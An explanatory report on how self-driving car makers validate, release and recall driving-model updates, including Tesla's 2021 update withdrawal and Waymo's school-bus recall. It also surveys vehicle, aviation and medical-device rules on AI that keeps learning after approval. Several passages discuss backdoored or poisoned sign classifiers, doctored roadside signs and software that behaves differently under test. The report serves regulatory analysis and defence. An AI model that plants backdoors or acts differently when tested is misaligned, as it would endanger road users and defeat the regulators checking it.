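After these tests, the developer can run the new model in shadow mode. The old model drives while the new one processes the same camera images without controlling anything, and the car uploads a short clip whenever their outputs differ. Suppose the outputs differ on 2,000 of a million signs, and reviewers find that the old model was right in 400 of those cases. The developer has then found 400 regressions on real roads, including some that nobody would have thought to put in a test set.

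Shadow mode misses the cases that both models get wrong, like the five in the table, because there is no disagreement to record. It also can't show what the new model's decisions would have led to. If the new model would have braked later, the old one has already slowed the car, so nobody finds out whether the new one would have stopped in time. Waymo's account of its learning loop doesn't mention a shadow stage between simulation and safety approval, so it is unclear how much the company relies on one.

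In a staged release, the new model controls a small group of cars first. This shows how other drivers react to it and limits how many people are exposed to a fault, but a small group may not meet a rare situation. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If 3,000 cars met 3,000 buses a week, a first group of 100 cars would meet about 100, and a fault that occurs at one bus in 500 would have only an 18% chance of appearing in the first week.

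The developer continues to monitor the cars after the whole fleet has the new version. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes this as checking whether the cars meet the measures on which the company based its approval. Monitoring can detect a fault too rare for the earlier stages to reveal, but only after it has occurred in traffic and only if someone is counting the right kind of event. These stages are all unlikely to activate a backdoor unless its trigger happens to be on the road.

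If monitoring reveals a serious fault, the developer can return the cars to the old version, provided it is still compatible with the current maps and hardware. This also brings back every fault the new version had corrected.

### Tesla withdraws an update

Late on Saturday, 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a software update to owners testing a beta version of its Full Self-Driving system. Claims Journal (2021) identified the update as version 10.3. By the next morning, owners were reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking.

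Tesla described its response in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). Within hours, it cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it switched off the warnings and automatic braking, restored an earlier version, or both. By Sunday evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a fix. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla had received 39 reports that might relate to the fault and knew of no crashes.

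The cause was a broken connection between two chips, which could occur when a car woke from a low-power parking mode. The neural networks on one chip then ran less regularly and could produce false speeds for nearby vehicles, which set off the warnings and the brakes. Tesla reported no error in the networks' parameters, so the networks could have scored perfectly on a fixed set of test images. To find this fault before release, testers would have had to wake a complete car from its parking mode and drive it near other vehicles.

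The reports amount to about one for every 300 cars. If each came from a different car, a first group of 100 cars would have had a 28% chance of producing at least one report in the same period, and a group of 1,000 a 96% chance. Tesla could have detected the problem with less than a tenth of the cars it used.

Central updating spread the fault overnight, but it also made the fault quick to correct, because Tesla could find the affected cars in its release records, reproduce the fault and send one correction to all of them. If the cars had been changing their own software, each of the 39 complaints might have been about a different fault. The withdrawal, though quick, temporarily left some owners without automatic braking that might have prevented a real crash.

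### Waymo's correction and the school buses

The illegal passes of stopped school buses that led to Waymo's December 2025 recall also began with a software update. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

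The change worsened something the engineers may not have been trying to alter. Testing the prediction software alone could have shown an improvement, because the danger came from how an older feature used the new predictions. Waymo did not explain why its pre-release tests missed the fault, or say whether the change involved retraining a model.

The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and in October engineers investigated a rise in such cases. On 30 October, a safety committee approved a correction outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo corrected the last car 56 days after the first known case. It knew of 12 citations for the fault during that period and no collisions. Its chronology does not mention returning to the version from before August.

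Waymo also refused the Austin school district's request to stop driving while school buses were operating. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep driving when there is proof that its cars are breaking traffic rules. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it had developed a correction and planned a recall, in an email NHTSA published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later.

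Some of the cars in the five later violations that the Austin district reported may not yet have received the correction, because the district counted from a letter that Waymo sent on 5 November, according to School Bus Fleet. That delay cannot explain the 2026 incidents. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Testing the driving model on its own would not have revealed this failure, because the wrong answer came from a person.

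The violations may have had several other causes. The incident that prompted NHTSA's first investigation, in October 2025, involved a car that came out of a side street and turned around the front of a bus, which is different from stopping and then driving on. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, so some may predate the August release. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the Austin district in December to discuss collecting data on different patterns of bus lights. The November correction could have fixed the fault it was meant for, and passed every test for it, while cars continued to pass buses for other reasons.

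On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported that it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Both statements can be true, but the months since March include the school summer holidays.

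Waymo's cars also kept having trouble with closed freeway lanes after a recall. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because the cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways, according to NHTSA (2026). In November, California barred the cars from its freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. This time, Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed another recall before the new software was ready, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

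The school-bus case shows that a central update can spread a regression through a whole fleet, and that a tested correction may not end the problem. Cars that changed their own prediction software could develop the same fault, but on different dates and in different forms. Waymo traced the rise in violations to one release because it knew which software each car ran. NHTSA can now separate the incidents before the correction from those after it.

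## What do vehicle rules and standards say about cars that learn?

Most vehicle rules, like NHTSA's inquiry into Waymo's recall, depend on knowing which software each car ran. The main UN rules on software tie approval to an identified software version. They do not ban online learning, but a car that changes its own parameters on every trip soon stops matching the approved version.

### The debate at the UN vehicle forum

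Much of the world's vehicle law begins at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The forum works under two main treaties. Countries in the 1958 Agreement, including the EU states, the UK and Japan, can issue type approvals under UN Regulations and recognise each other's approvals. The 1998 Agreement, whose members also include the United States and China, produces Global Technical Regulations, which take effect only when a country writes them into its own law. The forum's working party GRVA drafts the rules on automated driving.

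Learning in individual cars came up at GRVA in February 2021, during a discussion of Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021). The Russian delegate proposed treating AI as ordinary software with no design rules of its own, and said it was impossible to verify an AI system's performance. CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers, disputed the word "impossible" and pointed to black-box tests and statistical methods. But its delegate said regulators still had to address continuous learning in a single vehicle, as opposed to a whole fleet.

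The FIA, the world federation of motoring clubs, took the firmest position. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a delegate from OICA, the carmakers' world organisation, asked in September 2022 why the FIA preferred AI built for one task and trained on labelled examples. The FIA answered that this was a conservative position. OICA agreed with the FIA about online learning and supported GRVA's view that a new version of AI software needs approval before deployment if the software is relevant to type approval. The carmakers gave up little by agreeing, since fleet learning already lets them improve their cars through tested releases. The American delegate questioned the need to regulate AI at all.

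FIA Region I, the FIA's branch for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, presented its requirements in *Will AI Controlled Automated Vehicles Be Safe for Road Users?* (2023). The summary includes the line "Self-learning functions in operation not allowed". Another requirement is that owners can reset or change anything a car has learned from its driver. A car that learns from its driver is learning in operation, so the two requirements seem to conflict unless the ban covers the driving model and the reset rule covers narrow adaptation, such as a preferred following distance. The slides do not make this distinction. Tesla's planned driving styles could belong in either category, depending on what the car stores.

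FIA Region I also wanted authorities to be able to test the AI software throughout a vehicle's life, and to detect software that behaves differently when it recognises a test. A single approval test before sale would not allow them to do either.

In May 2023 the industry groups CLEPA and OICA presented *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), which argued that existing vehicle regulations still worked for the ways carmakers were using AI. France welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it. The delegate of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, advised GRVA to consider a general ban on online learning in cars. He also warned that map updates could make driving systems perform worse, a risk that a ban on changing parameters would not remove. OICA's delegate called "poisoned data" a major issue.

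GRVA had already decided in January 2023 that its group on cybersecurity and wireless updates should handle AI's cybersecurity risks, including such attacks, according to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence*. OICA's delegate had argued that the AI issue went beyond cybersecurity. Poisoning supports his argument, because the billboards in the traffic-light experiment corrupted the training data without anyone breaking into a computer.

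The debate led to UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*, which the World Forum adopted in June 2024. It recommends that developers validate AI systems before deployment and that software updates not "significantly modify certified functions" unless certification resumes. GRVA first drafted it as a resolution but changed the title to "guidance document" because the text was not mature enough. Canada and the European Commission thought it needed no endorsement.

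Much depends on how "significantly" is interpreted. The retrained classifier made fewer errors overall but missed more stop signs. A manufacturer could call that a minor improvement, while an authority that looked at stop signs separately would see a serious change to a certified function.

### The draft catalogue of AI risks

A separate UN group on AI took over the work. According to *AI*, UNECE's proposal to set up that group, manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, while approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how developers had built them. In April 2026 the group produced a draft catalogue of 23 risks, arranged by stage of development. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that the catalogue includes data poisoning, distribution shift and concept drift. Concept drift means the right answer to the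 same input has changed, as when a country lowers a speed limit.

The catalogue lists standards and laws that may help to manage each risk. The UK proposed adding two risks, weak control over suppliers and poor management of changes to AI models. Both matter for poisoning because a supplier could add the false examples, and a developer without good records of changes might not be able to find the last clean version of the model.

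None of this requires carmakers to do anything yet. In UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026), the group told the World Forum that its reference document was unfinished and asked for an extension until June 2027. The forum granted the extension, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

Another UN document that GlobalAutoRegs summarises defines continuous learning as incremental training during operation, and states that this does not occur in regulated automotive safety systems. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate, verify and assess again before releasing it as a controlled update. This wording describes current practice and does not ban continuous learning, though it would support a ban.

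A Dutch proposal from October 2026 could make central updates easier. GlobalAutoRegs describes an "AI Management System", under which authorities would check a manufacturer's processes for data, model development, testing and changes. One stated advantage is that model updates would not need re-approval. An audit of data handling might catch a careless labelling supplier that a road test would not reveal. But the authority would no longer examine each new model, so the manufacturer's own release tests would have to find every regression.

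### How UN Regulations 155 and 156 work

UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity and Regulation 156 covers software updates. Both have been in force since 2021, and the EU has required them for all new cars since July 2024. Under both, an authority first audits the manufacturer's processes and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It then approves each vehicle type after checking that the manufacturer has applied those processes to it.

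Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to assess the threats to a vehicle type, reduce the risks, manage those that come from suppliers, and monitor the cars for attacks after sale. The manufacturer must report the monitoring results to the authority at least once a year. The regulation has no specific rule on poisoned training data, but these duties clearly cover someone who breaks into the update server and replaces a model. They could reasonably cover a labelling company that sells false data, because that company is a supplier. It is harder to say whether they cover a doctored roadside sign. The camera works normally and nobody has hacked the car, so a manufacturer might not treat the sign as a cyber threat.

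Regulation 156 controls what happens when the manufacturer changes the software. Suppose it has retrained the sign classifier in an approved automated driving system:

1. The manufacturer identifies the new version, records data that can reveal tampering, and lists the vehicles and hardware for which it is suitable.
2. It works out whether the change affects any function or value covered by a type approval, including functions elsewhere in the car that depend on the classifier.
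3. If the approval is affected, the manufacturer applies to the authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one.
4. The manufacturer sends out the update in a form protected against tampering. If a wireless installation fails, the car must return to its previous version or enter a safe state.

A software identification number, the RXSWIN, links the car to its approval. The X stands for the number of a UN Regulation, so software covered by Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping has an R157SWIN. An inspector can read it through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer must change it when a software change leads to an extended or new approval, but may leave it unchanged after a smaller update. Two cars with the same RXSWIN can therefore run slightly different software, so a crash investigator also needs the manufacturer's more detailed records.

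Abate's *Current status on the interplay of AI, vehicle safety and responsible AI* shows how carmakers fit machine learning from fleet data into this procedure. In his flowchart, the car collects usage data and reports findings to the manufacturer, which decides whether the findings would improve the software. If so, it develops an update. When the update is relevant to type approval, the identification number goes up and the new version goes through company tests, an outside test organisation and the approval authority before it reaches the cars.

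Online learning does not fit the procedure. If the RXSWIN stayed the same while a car changed its own classifier, it would no longer identify software that anyone had approved. If it changed each time, 3,000 cars that each updated once a day would produce about 1.1 million versions a year for the manufacturer to assess. Regulation 156 also defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, which hardly describes a car adjusting its own classifier. The approval covers the behaviour that the authority assessed, and a manufacturer could not show that the changed car still behaves that way just by arguing that no update had taken place.

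A system that adapts only within narrow limits is much easier to approve. If a cruise control can vary its following gap only between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, testers can check both limits and several values between them. The car can then change the setting without leaving the approved range.

### What the 2026 regulations on automated driving change

In June 2026 the World Forum approved two regulations, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval under the 1958 Agreement, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is under the 1998 Agreement.

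Regulation 185 was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the treaty countries on 30 July, and it becomes law after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object.

A traditional vehicle rule might set a maximum stopping distance and describe the test track. In a session recorded in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the new regulations depend less on fixed pass-or-fail tests. They rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after sale. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show in the safety case that it can perform the whole driving task safely. The authority then judges whether the evidence is sufficient.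 The law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes that, under the draft, authorities could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

A safety case for a frozen model covers one function with known parameters. If the car learns in service, the same claims have to hold for every set of parameters it might reach, including any learned from poisoned data. A manufacturer could in principle make that argument if learning changed only a few parameters within strict limits, but nobody has published evidence that would support it for a whole driving network.

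UNECE's summaries of the two regulations mention neither a ban on online learning nor permission for it, and the plan for amending the regulations suggests the matter is unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the topics for the plan's second phase include "software parameter adaptation", thresholds for system updates, and driving systems that consist of a single AI model. "Software parameter adaptation" could refer to neural-network weights or only to bounded settings. Japan has proposed a separate review of single-model systems because their decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce and a crash is hard to trace to its cause. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group expects to deliver its final amendments by January 2029. Until then, the need for a convincing safety case will probably do more than any explicit ban to keep online learning out of approved cars.

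A document explaining how to apply the regulations is also unfinished. GRVA sent a revised version of UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) to the World Forum, which may adopt it in March 2027. The European Commission and its research centre proposed one of the amendments, on monitoring after sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would require manufacturers to analyse every reported occurrence but not to make every correction they identify. They would weigh the consequences of the problem against the effects of changing the software. That is sensible given how often retraining causes new faults, but it could also let manufacturers leave known faults in place. The safety of this approach therefore depends heavily on how closely the authority examines their reasons.

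Monitoring can use near misses as well as crashes. The European Commission told the drafting group about tests of safety indicators, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, that distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An indicator like this could reveal that a new release follows other cars too closely, but it would not reveal a dormant backdoor.

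In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, its advocacy director welcomed the new regulations but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not the final validation of the technology.

### Two voluntary standards

The safety case is also central to UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. The American safety organisation UL first published it in 2020, with Philip Koopman as principal author. The standard lists topics that the safety case must cover, including machine learning and changes over the product's life, and calls for independent assessment. It does not set a maximum crash rate or tell developers which technology to use. A developer whose cars learn in service would need to explain why the safety case stays valid as the cars change. A general statement that the learning algorithm is reliable would not be enough, for the same reasons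 that continued learning is so hard to test.

ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. The document covers how to select and check training data, how to test the finished model, and safety measures during operation. If monitoring reveals that road conditions no longer match the training data, the developer has grounds to revise the system. This process suits fleet learning, but a car that retrained itself would skip the checks between finding a problem and installing the solution.

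Neither standard is law by itself. A manufacturer can follow one to support its safety case, and a court might compare the manufacturer's conduct with it after a crash. The UN's draft risk catalogue refers to ISO/PAS 8800 for managing the risks it lists, so approval authorities could give the specification more weight.

### Why the EU's AI Act reaches cars only indirectly

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has more explicit rules on learning after sale than the vehicle regulations. Its definition of an AI system includes systems that adapt after deployment. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. The sign classifier that labelled a dirty speed-limit sign "stop" and then trained on its own answer created this kind of feedback loop. Article 15 also requires measures,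 where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pretrained components.

Under Article 43, a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the developer described them in advance, the original assessment covered them, and the technical documentation records them. For example, a developer might declare that a detection threshold may move between 0.4 and 0.6 during use. Movement within that range needs no new assessment, but a move to 0.8 would need one if it affected compliance with the Act.

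These provisions do not apply directly to the driving systems of type-approved cars. Article 2 and Annex I of the Act exempt products with their own approval systems, including motor vehicles and aircraft, from most of the high-risk rules. Instead, the Act amends the EU's vehicle laws. When the European Commission writes new technical rules for AI safety components under those laws, it must take into account the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Those requirements include the provisions on feedback loops and poisoning.

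The rule on predetermined changes is in a different part of the Act, so the Commission does not have to consider it for cars, though it could still create a similar rule. Until the Commission acts, a carmaker has no direct duty under Article 15 to protect a driving model's training data against poisoning.

The European Commission's current rules for fully automated vehicles date from 2022. They require manufacturers to maintain a safety management system and to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its lifetime. A 2026 amendment aligned several definitions with the UN framework and added requirements for automated parking, according to its preamble. The lifetime requirement is awkward for a car that learns, because evidence from the time of approval covers only the first version of its model.

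### Who pays when a car has learned something dangerous?

Product liability law determines who compensates victims after a crash, whereas approval rules apply mostly before one. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Cars on the market by then remain under the 1985 directive, which has no specific provisions on software or learning.

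Under the new directive, software is a product, and a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Under Article 7, courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer whose design allows unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If a car learned from its owner's habits to brake late for pedestrians, the manufacturer could not escape liability just by showing that the car braked correctly when it left the factory.

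Manufacturers could previously avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. That defence no longer works for defects caused by software updates under the manufacturer's control, or by the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If a car sold in 2027 reads stop signs correctly until a bad update in 2029, the manufacturer can be liable for the regression. It can also be liable if it knows of a serious fault and leaves the model unchanged.

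Article 13 of the directive prevents a manufacturer from reducing its liability merely because someone else, such as an attacker who poisoned the training data, also contributed to the harm. The victim still has to show that the car was defective, for instance because its learning system accepted doctored signs too easily. The manufacturer might reply that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The directive keeps this defence but lets member states restrict it. Researchers have published work on backdoored sign detectors since 2017, so the general danger is well known, but experts would probably disagree in court about whether anyone could have found a particular backdoor.

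Proving a defect is also harder if a car overwrites its parameters after a crash. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, but it cannot obtain parameters that no longer exist. However, where technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court may presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the victim shows that it is likely. A manufacturer that keeps no record of what its cars learned might then find it hard to rebut that presumption.

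The directive also normally ends a manufacturer's liability ten years after a product goes on the market. A substantial modification can restart that period, and the preamble lists continuous learning as one way this can happen. If a car was sold in 2027 and its learning amounted to a substantial modification in 2033, claims could remain possible until 2043.

### Approval before release in China, recall afterwards in America

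In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the law does not require type approval. NHTSA can investigate later and order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. No federal standard sets a performance requirement for the driving model. A company could therefore sell a car that uses online learning without NHTSA first approving the learning method. A state might still refuse permission for the car to operate, as California did with Waymo's cars on freeways.

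Recalls are harder when each car has learned separately, and the manufacturer would also need to explain why the corrected cars would not learn the same fault again.

In July 2026 NHTSA began gathering comments for new voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, comments are open until July 2027, and possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance, data monitoring and improvements after deployment. Global Technical Regulation 26 does not automatically change American law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the 1998 Agreement is expected to begin a process to adopt all or part of such a regulation, but can notify the forum that it cannot.

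China does more checking before an update is released. Since 2022, its industry ministry has required manufacturers to register wireless updates and to get its approval for any that involve automated driving at Level 3 or above. A Level 3 car drives itself but may prompt a person to take over, while a Level 4 car can bring itself to safety without help. A mandatory national standard on software updates, similar in purpose to UN Regulation 156, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

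Another mandatory standard, GB 44721, covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems. China published it on 30 July 2026, and it applies to new types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's delegate told GRVA that the country's rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions. Changes that a car makes by itself would be hard to approve under a system in which a ministry approves individual updates.

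Both systems have drawbacks when a release is faulty. In the United States, Waymo could start installing its school-bus correction within days of its own committee's decision, without waiting for an authority to test it. But the faulty August release had reached the fleet the same way. A Chinese or European authority might have caught that fault, but only if its tests included a stopped school bus. Prior approval offers even less protection against a backdoor whose trigger the authority does not know. It helps against poisoning mainly by keeping one identifiable version in the cars and giving the authority a chance to ask where the training data came from.

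### The rules compared

| Rule | Legal force in December 2026 | Learning in service | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in countries that apply it, including the EU | No specific rule | Not named; covered where it counts as a cyber threat or supplier risk |
| UN Regulation 156 | Same | Not banned, but hard to reconcile with approved, identified versions | Protects updates from tampering, not training data |
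| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | No ban in the official summary; parameter adaptation listed for later work | No specific rule in the official summary |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Needs adoption into national law | Same | Same |
| UN guidance on AI, 2024 | Not binding | No significant change to certified functions unless certification resumes | General recommendation to consider safety and security |
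| UN draft AI risk catalogue | Unfinished and not binding | Lists concept drift | Lists poisoning as a risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Safety measures continue during operation | Covered through checks on training data |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Safety case must remain valid after changes | Developer must address relevant risks in the safety case |
| EU AI Act | In force, but indirect for type-approved vehicles | Limits feedback loops; allows changes assessed in advance | Requires countermeasures where appropriate |
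| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Learning counts in judging whether a product is defective | An attacker's role does not by itself reduce the manufacturer's liability |
| US federal vehicle law | Binding; self-certification, then recalls | No prior approval of the learning method | No specific rule; a dangerous result can lead to a recall |
| Chinese update rules | Binding | Updates at Level 3 and above need approval | Depends on the checks before approval |

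## How do aviation and medicine treat systems that learn after approval?

Chinese and European authorities check important software changes before cars receive them, while American regulators mostly act afterwards. Aviation authorities also check first, and those in America and Europe have so far concentrated on AI that does not change in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has gone further and can approve a manufacturer's future changes in advance, if the manufacturer specifies them and how it will test them.

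### Learned AI and learning AI in American aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned AI", which is a frozen model, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in the operating environment. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, avoids the terms "offline" and "online" because readers might think "online" learning means learning over the internet.

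The FAA can handle learned AI with much of its existing procedure. Suppose a company trains a network to recognise runways in camera images. The company tests the network as part of the aircraft's design, the FAA accepts that version, and the company monitors it in service. The company may retrain the network on recorded flights, but every new version needs its own safety evidence. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often the company can release updates.

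If a neural network kept changing in flight, nobody could qualify each version, so the safety evidence would have to cover the learning process. The FAA warns that such a system might learn something inaccurate, or something true of only a few situations, and become less safe than it was at approval. It suggests that new regulations might require active monitoring or repeated certification.

The FAA finds it difficult to assess even learned AI, which stays fixed after training. Aviation engineers normally trace each part of a program to a written requirement, and each requirement to something the aircraft must do. They can't do this for a neural network, because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. The FAA therefore needs new kinds of evidence for fixed networks before it can take on networks that keep learning. In 2024 it thought that agreed methods for the most safety-critical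 learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It gave learning AI a lower priority and expected research on it to remain at the earliest stage for more than three years.

The FAA also wants companies to gain experience where a failure would do less harm, such as in experimental aircraft and small drones. The latest standards for collision avoidance, called ACAS X, already use risk models developed through machine learning, whereas the older system relied on scenarios that engineers had worked out.

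### Europe's position on online learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has excluded online learning more explicitly. Its clearest statement is in *EASA Concept Paper* (Soudain, March 2024), guidance that covers models "frozen" at the time of approval, "but not online learning processes". The guidance prepares companies for future rules and is not yet binding.

EASA also limits what a frozen model may do. Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA said it would initially accept networks in aircraft only up to level C if they were trained on labelled examples, and up to level D if they were trained without labels.

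By this standard, a network that reads stop signs would have trouble getting approval even if it never changed. A missed stop sign can kill people, so the network would probably be level A or B unless other parts of the car reliably caught its mistakes. Aviation is therefore stricter than the car industry about frozen networks as well as learning ones.

In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in NPA 2025-07. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they cover AI that assists people or works with them, whether trained on labelled or unlabelled data. EASA's summary of the proposal does not mention online learning. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* appeared. A second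 proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

EASA published a draft third edition of the concept paper in June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Adding reinforcement learning does not by itself allow an aircraft to learn in flight, because a developer can train a policy in a simulator and freeze it before use. EASA does not mention online learning in the announcement, so the 2024 exclusion remains its clearest public position.

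For a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed questions that aviation authorities should ask about AI. One is how an operator will detect declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour after deployment. This question matters for frozen models too.

### An aircraft standard that leaves out learning in flight

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have worked together on AI since 2019. Their draft standard for machine learning has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. In their slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee said the first edition would cover only supervised offline learning, and that this would limit risk "by preventing online learning".

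The committee treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A model that changes during a flight fits neither description. The committee stops at level C for aircraft, as EASA does. For air traffic control software, its draft goes one level higher than EASA's 2024 limit.

Progress on the standard has been slow. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee still hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

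The first edition also leaves out information security, which the committee plans to cover in a separate report. This omission matters for data poisoning, which EASA defines to include planting a backdoor. EASA's example is an attacker who labels large numbers of helicopter images as aircraft. The standard's data-quality requirements might catch careless labelling of that kind, but they were not written to defend against someone trying to avoid detection.

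### How the FDA approves changes in advance

A medical device maker in the United States normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed an exception for changes covered by a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

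A plan begins with a **description of modifications**, which lists the changes the maker intends to make. Each change must be specific enough to test, such as "retrain the model on images from two more types of scanner" rather than "improve the model". The device must keep its intended use, so a plan for software authorised to help people take heart images could not allow it to start diagnosing cancer. The maker also states whether software or people will carry out each change, and whether every device will get the same version.

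The **modification protocol** explains how the maker will carry out and check each change. It has four parts:

1. Data management covers how the maker will collect and label new data, and how it will keep test data separate from training data.
2. Retraining practices state which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining.
3. Performance evaluation sets the tests and the pass marks. If a new version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release it.
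4. Update procedures cover how the new version will reach users, what the maker will tell them, and how it will monitor the results.

Keeping the test data separate is important because a maker can retrain as often as it likes. If 20 inadequate versions each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the probability of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

In the **impact assessment**, the maker compares the device before and after each change and weighs the benefits against the risks. The maker must also consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. If a plan lets each version be half a percentage point less accurate than the last, ten releases could reduce accuracy from 99% to 94% without any failing its test. Comparing each version with the one the FDA originally reviewed would prevent this.

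### One device with a plan

Caption Guidance is software that helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. It analyses the live picture, shows the user how to move the probe, and records the image when the quality is good enough. The FDA authorised it in February 2020. In its January 2021 action plan for AI in medical devices, the FDA highlighted the manufacturer's use of a predetermined change control plan for future modifications.

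Narang and colleagues described the main test of the device in *JAMA Cardiology* in 2021. Eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients. Heart specialists judged the images good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in 98.8% of patients, and the size of the right ventricle in 92.5%.

Retraining the software under the manufacturer's plan would be a form of fleet learning. The manufacturer would train a new version, test it against criteria the FDA had already accepted, and release it only if it passed. The software would not learn from individual scans while nurses were using it.

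The FDA's guidance allows something closer to online learning, because a plan can include changes that software makes automatically and versions that differ between hospitals or patients. But no authorised device is publicly known to retrain its main model continuously on the patients it serves. The FDA's public summaries are often too short to rule this out for every device. However, the agency said in 2019 that the AI devices it had authorised typically used algorithms locked before sale.

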